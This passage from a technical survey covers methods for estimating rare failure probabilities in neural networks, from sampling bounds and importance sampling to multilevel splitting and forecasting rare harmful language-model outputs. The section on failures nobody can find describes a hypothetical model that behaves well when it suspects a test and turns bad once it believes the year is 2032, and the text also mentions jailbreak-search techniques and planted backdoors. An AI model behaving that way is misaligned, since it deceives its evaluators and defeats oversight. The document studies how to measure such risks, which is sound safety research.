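Estimating the probability $p$ of a failure takes even more draws than showing that it is small. The error matters only relative to $p$, and the number of draws needed for a fixed relative error grows as $1/p$ (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020, *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*). *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the usual rule that a probability of $10^{-r}$ takes $10^{r+2}$ draws to estimate with a relative error of 10%.

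Hoeffding's inequality requires far more draws. Guaranteeing an error of at most $t$ in one direction with 99% confidence takes $\ln(100)/(2t^2)$ of them. The number is this large because the inequality covers the worst case, a probability near one half, where counts vary the most. It does not use the fact that the count of a rare event varies very little.

| Goal | Draws at one in 1,000 | Draws at one in a billion |
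|---|---|---|
| Show that $p$ is lower, with no failures | 4,603 | 4.6 billion |
| Measure $p$ with a 10% standard error | 100,000 | 100 billion |
| Hoeffding bound with an error of at most $p$ | 2.3 million | $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ |

Some of these sample sizes are practical for small networks. Webb and colleagues ran 10 billion plain samples through a tiny collision-detection network in about three minutes, and 5 billion through a small image classifier in about twenty minutes. With a DenseNet of two million parameters, they ran only 5 million samples in an hour. At that speed, 4.6 billion samples would take 38 days.

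Those samples vary only the noise around one image. To estimate the probability of failure over both images and noise, each sample needs a new image too. Reusing a few thousand photographs would miss any kind of fragile image not among them.

Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, reduced the number of samples needed by testing only whether the probability is below a chosen threshold. With a fixed sample size, their version of the bound would require over 55 million samples for an error of 0.001. Their tool, PROVERO, starts with tests that need few samples but can detect only a large gap between the probability and the threshold. If the threshold is 0.1 and the true probability is 0.3, it stops after 4,246 samples. The saving disappears when the probability is close to the threshold. In their experiments on large image classifiers,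 they set both the threshold and the error tolerance to 0.001, so a "yes" rules out only probabilities above 0.002, which is two million times the aviation limit.

### Extrapolating a normal curve

Fitting a normal distribution takes fewer samples than counting rare failures, because a formula gives the tail probability. A thousand samples are enough to estimate the mean and standard deviation. If the failure threshold is six standard deviations above the mean, the estimated probability of failure is about one in a billion.

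But the tail of a normal curve is extremely sensitive to the curve's width. If the true standard deviation is 5% larger than the estimate, the threshold is only 5.7 standard deviations away and the failure probability is 5.6 times higher. Sampling alone produces errors of this order. With $n$ draws from a normal distribution, the standard error of the estimated spread is $1/\sqrt{2n}$ of its value, or 2.2% for 1,000 draws. The mean is uncertain too, and together they give the distance $z$ to the threshold a standard error of

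$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + z^2/2}{n}} \approx 0.14.$$

For a true probability of one in a billion, 95% of estimates from 1,000 draws would then fall between about 0.2 and 5 in a billion. With 100,000 draws, 95% would fall within about 20% of the true value.

All of this assumes that the distribution is exactly normal. Suppose instead that the noise is slightly stronger in half the draws, so that the output has a standard deviation of 1.1 in that half and 0.9 in the other. The kurtosis of the mixture is 3.12, compared with 3 for a normal curve. The difference would usually go unnoticed in a sample of 1,000, where the standard error of the kurtosis is about 0.15. Yet the probability of exceeding six overall standard deviations is 11 in a billion. More draws do not correct this error, because the estimate from the fitted normal curve converges to one in a billion.

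### A proposal to certify AI systems this way

Levy and Perl want regulators to rely on such estimates. They argue that laws like the EU AI Act require high-risk systems to be robust but don't specify an acceptable failure rate. In their certification procedure, a public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances the system must withstand. The developer then uses the normal-fit method RoMA and its extension gRoMA to calculate an upper bound on the failure probability. The system passes if this bound is below the limit. The tester doesn't need access to the network's weights, and anyone who repeats the test with the same limits can challenge the certificate.

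Their example is a camera network that detects pedestrians for automatic emergency braking. They borrow aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours and share it among three disturbances, which are glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise:

$$\sum_i \omega_i\, P(\text{failure under disturbance } i) \le 10^{-9},$$

where $\omega_i$ is how often the disturbance occurs. If scratches affected one hour in 10,000, the network could fail with a probability of up to one in 100,000 while the lens is scratched, provided that the other disturbances used none of the budget. Sensor noise is always present, so its weight is 1 and the network must meet the full one-in-a-billion limit under it. Levy and Perl report no measurements. They call the example a proof of concept and leave a test on a real system to future work.

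The limit is a rate per hour, whereas RoMA estimates a probability per perturbed image, and Levy and Perl do not convert between them. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 108,000 an hour. If a single misread frame caused a failure and errors were independent, the limit per frame would be about one in $10^{14}$. Real systems combine frames, and errors in successive frames tend to occur together, so the right limit could be much less strict, but it would have to be calculated.

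The sample size is a bigger obstacle. Levy and Perl say that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate in advance how many samples are needed for an error margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence. They do not give the number, which is $2.3 \times 10^{18}$. At one network run per sample and a million runs per second, that would take 73,000 years. gRoMA applies the inequality to whole images, each of which needs about 1,000 runs, so the test would take about 1,000 times as long. A million images would be enough if the developer knew for certain that every image's failure probability lay within a specific range 0.0000007 wide, but a developer who knew that would have little need for the test.

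Even with unlimited samples, the bound would cover only the error from testing a finite number of images. Each image's score still comes from a fitted normal curve, and if those curves underestimate the tail, averaging over more images makes the result more precise without correcting that error. Besides the dependence on normality, Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding bounds may reject systems that are safe enough, and that random sampling could miss a narrow region of failures and so lead to an unsafe system being certified.

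For scores that are not normally distributed, Levy and Perl suggest either testing every disturbance or narrowing the range of disturbances. Both options suit a camera poorly, because nobody can test every pattern of pixel noise and a narrower range could leave out glare. For conditions outside the certified range, they propose a monitor that brings the car to a safe state. The overall failure probability then also depends on how often the monitor misses such conditions.

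The two-stage procedure does not depend on RoMA, however. The second stage could instead use a run of 4.6 billion draws without a failure, which requires no assumption of normality, or any method that gives a valid upper bound with less computation.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures common and then corrects for having done so. Let $f$ be the true density of the inputs. The method draws inputs from another density $q$ that produces more failures, and gives each failure a weight of $f/q$:

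$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[x_i \text{ fails}]\;\frac{f(x_i)}{q(x_i)}, \qquad x_i \sim q.$$

If a failing input is a million times more likely under $q$ than under $f$, it counts as one millionth of a failure. The expected value of $\hat p$ is exactly $p$ as long as $q$ can produce every failing input.

If a linear network's answer changes when normal noise along the gradient exceeds six standard deviations, plain sampling needs about 100 billion draws to estimate the failure probability with a 10% error. If the tester shifts the centre of the noise six standard deviations along the gradient, about half the draws fail. To correct for the shift, the tester weights each failure by its probability density under the original noise divided by its density under the shifted noise. This weight is $e^{-18}$, about 15 in a billion, for a draw exactly at the threshold, and smaller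 for failures further out. With this method, about 690 draws give the same error.

When the input has many coordinates, a poor choice of $q$ makes the weights vary so much that a few draws dominate the estimate. If $q$ is noise with a standard deviation 1% too large in each of a photograph's 150,528 coordinates, the small mismatches multiply, and weights typically differ from their median by a factor of about 250. Webb and colleagues rejected importance sampling because it scales poorly in this way. A shift along one direction avoids the problem because the weight then depends on a single coordinate, but the tester has to know the direction.

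*Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* (Tit and Furon, 2024) uses adversarial attacks to find where failures are likely and samples there. The paper reports accurate estimates on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the method depends on the quality of the attack and cannot handle images as large as ImageNet's.

In *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022), Arief, Cen and colleagues used a neural network to help construct the sampling distribution. On a traffic-sign classifier, their method was over 600 times more efficient than the comparison method. They also warned that rare failures can lead to serious, hard-to-detect underestimates of risk.

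This can happen when there are separate failure regions. Suppose the linear network's answer also changes when the noise goes six standard deviations in the opposite direction, so that the true probability is two in a billion. If the samples are centred on the first region, each has a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-33}$ of landing in the second, so the estimate will be one in a billion, half the true value, and its standard error will look small. If a sample did land in the second region, its weight would be about $3 \times 10^{23}$ and the estimate would be absurdly high. If the missed region began at five standard deviations instead of six, it would be the more probable of the two, and the estimate would be almost 300 times too low.

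Bai and colleagues search for every region of failing inputs before sampling. For a ReLU network with normal inputs, they use an exact optimisation method to find the most probable failing input. They then exclude the half-space beyond that point and search again, until no failing inputs remain. Finally, they sample from an equal mixture of normal distributions, each centred on one of the points found. They prove that the number of samples needed for a given relative error grows at most polynomially with the failure threshold, while the failure probability falls exponentially.

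The search limits this method. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) applied the same idea to an MNIST classifier with only two layers of 20 units, and described the number of such points as "huge". Finding each one requires solving another optimisation problem, which may take exponential time.

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, propose a different safeguard. A verification technique called abstract interpretation finds regions that together contain every failing input, along with many harmless ones. Importance sampling then estimates how much of each region consists of failing inputs, although the samples may still miss a small pocket of failures. The paper presents the algorithm without experiments.

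More recent methods learn $q$ from samples. *Gradient-free Importance Sampling Scheme for Efficient Reliability Estimation* (2025) first samples from an approximation to the distribution of failing inputs, then fits a second distribution to those samples to estimate the failure probability. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) uses several normalizing flows, networks that learn to turn simple noise into a complicated distribution. A mixture can cover several failure regions at once. However, no method that learns from earlier samples can cover a region that those samples never reached. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies importance sampling to language models.

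### Multilevel splitting

Adaptive multilevel splitting, the method that Webb and colleagues use, approaches a rare failure through a series of less rare events. Let $s$ be the margin with its sign reversed, so that the network fails when $s \ge 0$. Choose levels $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K = 0$, with $L_0 = -\infty$. Then

$$P(s \ge 0) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1}).$$

If each factor is one tenth, nine of them make one in a billion. In the linear example with a threshold at six standard deviations, the levels would lie at 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26, 4.75, 5.20, 5.61 and 6.00 standard deviations. They get closer together because a normal tail falls ever more steeply. The algorithm does not use that fact. It finds each level from the samples:

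1. Draw $N$ random inputs and calculate $s$ for each.
2. Set the next level so that one tenth of the inputs are above it, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are $N$ inputs again.
4. Move each copy by many small random steps, refusing any step that would take it below the level. The steps follow a rule that preserves the input distribution above the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the fractions.

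Webb and colleagues typically used 10,000 inputs and up to 1,000 steps per copy, so each round takes up to 10 million network runs. Estimating a probability of one in a billion would take about 80 million runs. If the steps made the copies fully independent, the relative error would be about 9%, and plain sampling would need about 1,500 times as many runs to be as accurate.

The method was tested on 500 safety properties of the collision-detection network. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of them could be violated. Splitting found violations of all 172 and estimated a violation probability of zero for the other 328. Plain sampling missed eight of the rarest violations even with 10 billion samples. A typical splitting run took three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling.

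On image classifiers, the estimates also agreed with plain sampling wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to measure. For DenseNet, the 5 million draws could check only probabilities above roughly one in a million. For rarer failures, the main evidence that the estimates are accurate is that repeated runs agree and the estimates settle as the number of steps grows. Too few steps leave the copies clustered around the samples they were copied from, which biases the result. CIFAR-10 needed more steps than MNIST, whose images have about a quarter as many input values. An estimate of zero does not prove that a network is safe, because the algorithm stops and returns zero once its running estimate falls below a chosen minimum.

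Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, turned splitting into a test with a stated error rate. They replace only the input furthest from failure at each step, rather than discarding nine tenths of the inputs at once. If the algorithm makes a set number of replacements without reaching a failure, it certifies that the failure probability is below a chosen limit $p$. The required number of replacements grows with the logarithm of $1/p$. With two inputs and a 1% chance of wrongly certifying a network, it is 64 for a limit of one in $10^{10}$ and 167 for one in $10^{30}$. At about 50 network runs per replacement, the test for one in $10^{10}$ takes 3,200 runs, whereas counting failures among random inputs would need 46 billion.

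A test with only two inputs rejects many safe networks. According to the paper's formulas, it would certify a network 100 times safer than the limit only about one time in seven. With 20 inputs, the test takes 512 replacements, or about 26,000 runs, and the same network passes 96% of the time. The error rate also relies on the assumption that each replacement is independent of the surviving inputs, which is exactly true only after infinitely many random steps.

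Webb and colleagues suggested using gradients to choose better steps. Tit, Furon and Rousset later built an estimator that uses the network's gradients (*Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, 2023).

Splitting relies on the margin falling gradually as inputs approach a failure. Suppose that most failures lie in an isolated pocket with a probability of one in 10 million, surrounded by inputs with a large margin. The chance that any of the first 10,000 inputs lands in the pocket is 0.1%. If none does, the algorithm discards the inputs around the pocket and moves towards inputs with smaller margins, which lead to some other, much rarer failure. Nearly all runs therefore give similar estimates that are far too low. The method is still right on average, because the rare run that hits the pocket gives an estimate about 1,000 times too high, but thirty runs will probably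 all miss it. Plain counting would do better here, because 100 million draws would contain about ten failures.

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the margin with a learned score. A network maps each input to a list of features, and the score measures how close these are to the features of known failures. This could reveal a route to failure that the margin doesn't show, but only towards failures like those in the labelled examples. On 100 MNIST images, where plain sampling gave an average failure rate of 0.40%, the method's estimates had an average error 400 to 500 times smaller than those of subset simulation, the engineering version of splitting.

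Subset simulation gave 0.96%, which is 2.4 times the true rate of 0.40%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a badly chosen threshold, so the comparison may reflect the settings more than the method, especially as Webb and colleagues got accurate results from splitting on MNIST. A failure rate of 0.40% is also not rare, since 25,000 plain random samples would measure it to within 10%. SCARCE guarantees, with 95% confidence, that its estimate is at most 20 times the true probability. A limit on how far the estimate can fall below the true probability would be more useful for safety, because underestimates are the dangerous errors.

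Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, also warn that approximate methods can miss important failures and overestimate robustness. They offer a statistical test meant to avoid such approximations.

### Extreme-value fits

Extreme-value theory is a compromise between counting failures and assuming the shape of the whole distribution. It fits a curve to the largest values only. For most familiar distributions, the amount by which a value exceeds a high threshold $u$ approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

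$$P(X > u + y \mid X > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

Here $\beta$ sets the scale and $\xi$ the shape. A positive $\xi$ gives a heavy tail, a negative one gives a tail that stops at a finite value, and as $\xi$ approaches zero the formula becomes $e^{-y/\beta}$. Fitting this formula estimates the tail's shape from the data, whereas fitting a normal distribution fixes the shape in advance.

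This freedom makes the estimates much less certain. Suppose a tester takes 10,000 draws, fits the curve to the largest 100 and finds $\xi = 0$, with a failure threshold far enough out to give a probability of one in a billion. The standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.1. If $\xi$ is really 0.1, the probability is about 7 in 10 million, 700 times higher. If it is −0.1, failure is impossible. An error range that includes this uncertainty is therefore almost useless at one in a billion, but its width at least shows that the estimate is unreliable. A normal fit to the same data would give a narrow range and no sign that the shape might be wrong.

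The theorem behind the formula also applies only in the limit of a very high threshold, and real samples may not reach far enough. For a normal distribution, the limiting shape is $\xi = 0$, which is an exponential tail. But an exponential tail that starts at the highest 1% and has the correct average excess gives a probability of 200 in a billion at six standard deviations, which is 200 times the true value. This error overestimates the risk, which is at least safer than underestimating it. The estimate is too low if a hidden unit switches on beyond the largest sample and makes the output steeper, because every extreme-value fit assumes that the tail continues in the same way past the data.

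Weng and colleagues (2018) had this kind of problem when they applied extreme-value theory to gradients. They sampled the gradient at points near an image, used the largest values to estimate the local Lipschitz constant, and from it estimated a lower bound on the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. Webb and colleagues, citing work by Goodfellow, point out that this "lower bound" is often higher than the size of a perturbation already known to change the answer. The gradient can be small at every sampled point and very large in between, just as nearly every random point on a staircase is flat, however high the steps are.

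## Rare outputs of language models and the Gaussian estimate

Most of the estimates so far concern small noise added to one image. For a language model, the practical question is usually how often it will do something harmful across everything people might type. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center studied a version of this question that is simple enough to check.

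A language model reads a string of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a logit. Wu and Hilton always took the token with the highest logit as the output, so the same input always gives the same output. They then fixed a recipe for drawing random inputs, picked a target token $t$, and asked for the probability that the model outputs $t$:

$$P\big(z_t(X) > z_i(X) \text{ for every other token } i\big).$$

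Each draw of $X$ is a completely new string, not a slightly altered copy of one input, so the results only cover variation across different inputs. They don't test whether small changes to a single input produce normally distributed changes in the output.

### The test

The eight recipes included hexadecimal characters, Python code that ends with a colon, English words, Spanish words and a simple pattern for the model to continue. Each recipe drew the token at each position independently, so the "English" inputs were strings of unrelated words. Inputs were 21 to 34 tokens long. The models were transformers with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens.

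To measure the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each recipe. They then picked 256 target tokens per recipe and model, all with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. For hexadecimal inputs, the two larger models had only 159 and 135 such tokens, so Wu and Hilton used all of them. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion draws, so the measured probabilities of the rarest tokens are uncertain by about half.

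Each estimation method could use about 65,000 runs of the model. With that many runs, plain sampling would almost never produce the target token, so its estimate would nearly always be zero.

### A normal curve for the logit gap

Gaussian Logit Difference is the simplest method. For each random input it records the gap between the target's logit and the largest logit,

$$\Delta = z_t - \max_i z_i,$$

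and the model outputs the target when this gap reaches zero. As RoMA does with the runner-up score, the method fits a normal curve, here with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and reads off the probability of reaching zero. Unlike RoMA, it does not first test whether the values look normal.

Wu and Hilton actually used a more flexible formula based on the density of the normal curve:

$$\exp\!\left(-\Big(\frac{a\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon}\Big)^2 + b\right) + c.$$

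They chose $a$, $b$, $c$ and $\epsilon$ separately for each recipe and model to fit the true probabilities as well as possible. This gave the normal curve a large advantage. For example, if the curve had been too narrow by the same factor for every token, $a$ would have corrected it.

### Recombining two parts of the activations

Quadratic Logit Decomposition was developed after a normal fit failed. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about the project, Hilton (2025) said that the team first modelled the logits as Gaussian but found that the body of the distribution did not capture its tails. They dropped the normal curve but kept one of its consequences, that uncorrelated parts of a joint normal distribution are independent.

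The method works on the model's final activation vector, the 512 numbers computed just before the logits. It first whitens these numbers, which means changing coordinates so that they are uncorrelated and each have variance 1. It then finds the shortest vector in the new coordinates that would make the model output the target, and splits every sampled activation vector into a part $a$ along that direction and a remainder $b$. If the two parts are independent, any $a$ can be combined with any $b$, even one from a different input. So 65,536 samples give 4.3 billion combinations, and the estimate is the share of them that produce the target. Sorting the values of $a$ avoids having to check each combination separately.

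Recombining helps more when the two parts contribute more evenly. If they contribute equally, the number of samples needed falls from about $1/p$ to about $1/\sqrt{p}$. For a probability of one in a billion, that is a drop from about a billion samples to roughly 32,000. If the target depends only on $a$ being extreme, recombining doesn't help.

The method's weak point is its assumption that $a$ and $b$ are independent. Whitening removes only correlation, and uncorrelated quantities can still be completely dependent. For example, a standard normal variable $Z$ is uncorrelated with $Z^2$, even though $Z$ determines $Z^2$. When Wu and Hilton gave the method many more samples, it improved but levelled off at a worse score than importance sampling. More samples would have fixed an uneven split between $a$ and $b$, so they attribute the plateau to the independence assumption.

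### Searching for inputs that produce the target

The other two methods are forms of importance sampling. One samples each position independently but favours tokens that, according to the gradient, raise the target's logit. It can miss combinations of tokens, such as when a target appears only if the last two tokens match. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, replacing one token at a time and favouring inputs with a high target logit. It adapts a technique that researchers use to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training.

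These methods need a separate search for every target, while the normal fit and the recombination method can use the same 65,000 runs for all 256 targets. Although the compute budgets are equal for a single target, the search methods need far more compute to cover all of them.

### The ranking

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ with the Itakura–Saito loss,

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1.$$

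This loss depends only on the ratio of the two numbers and is larger for underestimates than for overestimates by the same factor. An estimate ten times too low gives a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high gives 1.4. They also reported squared errors of the logarithm, which gave the same overall ranking and are easier to interpret. The table converts those errors into the typical factor by which an estimate was wrong.

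| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single constant for all targets | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

The normal fit did only slightly better than a constant that does not depend on the target token. On the Itakura–Saito loss, the fit did worse than the constant for two of the 24 combinations of recipe and model.

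The narrow range of targets made the test hard for any normal fit. On a normal curve, probabilities of $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$ lie 4.3 and 6.0 standard deviations from the mean, so modest differences in tail shape between tokens are enough to put them in the wrong order. The method might do better at telling a common token from a rare one. But the reason for using a curve is to estimate the rare tokens, and among those, distance in standard deviations was a poor predictor of which were rarer.

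A likely cause is that a few input tokens can determine the output. Suppose a model outputs the target only after one particular word, which ends one input in a million. That word raises the gap from about −12 to above zero, and the gap stays far below zero for all other inputs. Most samples of 65,000 inputs would include no input ending in that word, so it would not affect the fitted mean and standard deviation.

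### Scoring without the true answers

Many of the raw importance-sampling estimates were exactly zero, which would make the loss infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted the estimates with a fitted formula $ax^c + b$. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that fitting this formula requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

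They reran the comparison without this adjustment, using a loss that stays finite at zero. Importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens. Quadratic Logit Decomposition avoided zeros, but its estimates were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Under losses that penalize underestimates heavily, that bias helped it outperform Parulekar and Liu's own method. Importance sampling's lead in 2024 therefore depended partly on the adjustment.

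Parulekar and Liu's method applies multilevel splitting to the model's activations instead of its input text. The method requires assuming a distribution for the activations, and Parulekar and Liu compared a normal distribution with the heavier-tailed Student's t. In matched settings, the loss was typically about five times higher with the normal distribution. This is some of the most direct evidence against a normal tail in these models, though both versions assume that the whitened coordinates are independent.

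With the heavier tail, the method had a lower squared log error than Quadratic Logit Decomposition at all three model sizes. Its estimates were less biased but more scattered from token to token. On hexadecimal inputs it severely underestimated some probabilities, which Parulekar and Liu attribute to the assumed tail being wrong there too.

### Failures that nobody can find

Importance sampling performed better in the original comparison, but Wu and Hilton still preferred to develop the other approach. Importance sampling has to find at least one input that causes the failure, which is sometimes infeasible. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input with a given hash, but it is easy to estimate the probability of that hash as $2^{-256}$ by treating the output as random.

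In the safety version of this example, a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Hilton imagines a model that changes its behaviour once it believes the year is 2032. Testers could forge newspaper articles from that year, but a capable model might notice inconsistencies. They could instead randomise the details of the articles so that a tiny share would convince the model, and then estimate the probability of bad behaviour from the model's internals.

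The Alignment Research Center's 2024 paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* illustrates how such an estimate might work. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability is $10^{-40}$, which is far too small to measure by sampling. This result depends on the independence assumption, since the probability would be 1% if the features always occurred together.

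The same article proposes a more systematic method that, like Kuang and Lin's, carries a joint normal distribution from layer to layer, so their counterexample applies to it too. The Center acknowledged that its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling in experiments.

People at Hilton's talk raised doubts about the wider plan. One asked why the probability of failure under an ordinary input distribution should tell us much about failures on inputs that an adversary chooses. Hilton replied that adversarial training has the same problem, since someone must always think of plausible situations to train on. Another attendee pointed out that real threats would probably involve long interactions, not a single output. Hilton agreed that handling such interactions, including any programs the model runs, sounded "scarily ambitious".

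### Estimates without samples

By 2025 the Alignment Research Center had turned to simpler networks and a more precise goal. It conjectured that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, some method based on the network's structure can do at least as well. The Center calls this the matching sampling principle. The method may need information about hidden structure, such as a planted backdoor. *Competing with sampling* presents this work as a step towards estimating how often a model would cause a catastrophe. An early result concerned the probability that all the outputs of a random one-layer ReLU network are active at once. Hilton reported that the Center's method improved faster than sampling as the amount of computation increased.

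The 2026 paper *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* extended this to deeper random networks. Its method starts from a normal approximation at each layer and corrects it with higher cumulants. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, some versions of the method matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

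The method's advantage was greatest for rare events. The researchers replaced the last activation with a step function that activates only for inputs above 3, then estimated how often it activates. Using about as much compute as 5,700 samples, the method had a relative error below 30% for probabilities around two in a million. Plain sampling with the same compute would almost always have returned zero. A normal curve with the right corrections therefore describes the tail well for these networks.

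Those corrections work because the weights are random and the layers are wide. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. Training causes a deeper problem because, as the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains, it can make particular high-order departures from normality important, and the method does not track them.

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny trained models. The Center's article on *AlgZoo* says that matching sampling on most of the larger models, one of which has 432 parameters, would be a major research breakthrough. The Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms, but for random networks rather than trained ones.

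### Forecasting from a small set of queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) took a more practical approach and applied it to full-sized commercial models. A developer might test a few thousand queries before release, while users send billions. The researchers wanted to use the test queries to predict the worst of the queries users send after release.

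Language models normally sample their outputs at random, so a query that produces a refusal once may produce something harmful when it is run again. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability, $p$. These probabilities differ between queries even when no test query elicits the behaviour, and the largest ones help predict how high the probabilities would be in a bigger set of queries.

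They convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, and assume that the share of queries above a high score falls exponentially:

$$P(\text{score} > \psi) \approx e^{\,b - c\psi}.$$

Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ exceeds. Setting the share to $1/n$ gives

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx K\,n^{-1/c}, \qquad K = e^{-b/c}.$$

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has one above $10^{-4}$. The tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent from 6 to 4, and under the formula each further tenfold increase multiplies it by two thirds again. The forecast is then that one query in 10,000 has an elicitation probability above about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 has one above about 1.7%. In practice, the method fits a straight line to the ten highest scores.

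For comparison, Jones and colleagues fitted a normal curve to all the scores. They tested both methods on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 substances. They also tested both on system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) that might lead the model to choose misaligned actions in multiple-choice questions. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

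| Forecast | Fit to the ten highest scores | Normal fit to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the later queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The normal fit was worst at predicting how common dangerous queries are, typically missing by a factor of several thousand. Its error grew from 3.3 to 4.0 as the test set grew from 100 to 1,000 queries. This was partly because Jones and colleagues made forecasts only for behaviour too rare to expect in the test set, so larger test sets came with rarer targets. But the other method was tested on the same targets, and its forecasts improved slightly as the test set grew.

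The fit to the highest scores also produced some large errors. Its forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude.

The normal fit's forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the fit to the highest scores. Jones and colleagues take 50% as the mark of an unbiased forecast, but even a perfect forecast of $Q(n)$ would be too low about 63% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of $n$ queries exceeds $Q(n)$. The fit to the highest scores therefore leans further towards overestimating risk than the 50% benchmark suggests, which is the safer direction.

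The assumed tail leads to a Gumbel distribution for the largest of many values, one of the three shapes that extreme-value theory allows. Jones and colleagues justify this choice by analogy with training. Keeping the worst of many queries is a kind of optimisation, and the loss of language models tends to fall as a power of the effort spent on training. The analogy is a reason to try the formula, but it doesn't prove that the formula holds. When they measured elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling, many plots were roughly straight at the top, but some were not.

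The comparison shows that the middle of the scores predicted the extremes poorly. It does not identify the exact shape of the tail, because the maximum of many normal values also approaches a Gumbel distribution. A normal tail would fall faster than the straight line, which might explain some of the overestimates.

These tests reached at most 500,000 queries, far short of billions. In every test, the later queries came from the same generator as the earlier ones, whereas real attackers change their approach when one fails. Even if the generator stays the same, a small test set can miss a rare kind of query that reliably breaks the model, and the ten highest scores then don't reflect that risk.

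## What random noise reveals about worst-case perturbations

Random noise almost never produces a small adversarial perturbation. But if the boundary between correct and incorrect answers is nearly flat, we can estimate the distance to the nearest error from how often larger noise causes errors.

### From an error rate to a distance

Suppose that a flat boundary lies at distance $d$ from an image, and add independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part is a single normal number with standard deviation $\sigma$, so the error rate is $\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma)$, and therefore

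$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

The distance is the noise level $\sigma$ times the number of standard deviations at which the normal tail probability equals the error rate. The formula does not include the number of coordinates $n$, but the length of the noise vector depends on it and is about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. For noise of 0.1 per coordinate in a 150,528-dimensional photograph, that length is about 39.

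| Error rate at noise of 0.1 | Distance to the boundary | Noise length divided by distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 | 167 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.31 | 126 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 82 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 | 65 |

Making errors ten million times rarer moves the boundary only 2.6 times as far away. To move it to a distance of 5, a network would need an error rate of about 4 in $10^{17}$, even under much stronger noise of 0.6 per coordinate.

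If the boundary is not flat, the formula can overestimate or underestimate the distance to the nearest error. A network might have a thin spike of errors very close to the image that noise almost never hits. Or all its errors might lie more than 38.96 away. Noise of 0.1 would still cause an error in 1% of draws, so the formula would put the nearest error only 0.23 away. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the formula holds for real networks.

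### Tests on image classifiers

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues tested the flat-boundary prediction on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019). For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then searched for the nearest error with an attack that takes repeated gradient steps. If the boundary were flat, that error would lie 2.33 times the noise level away from the image.

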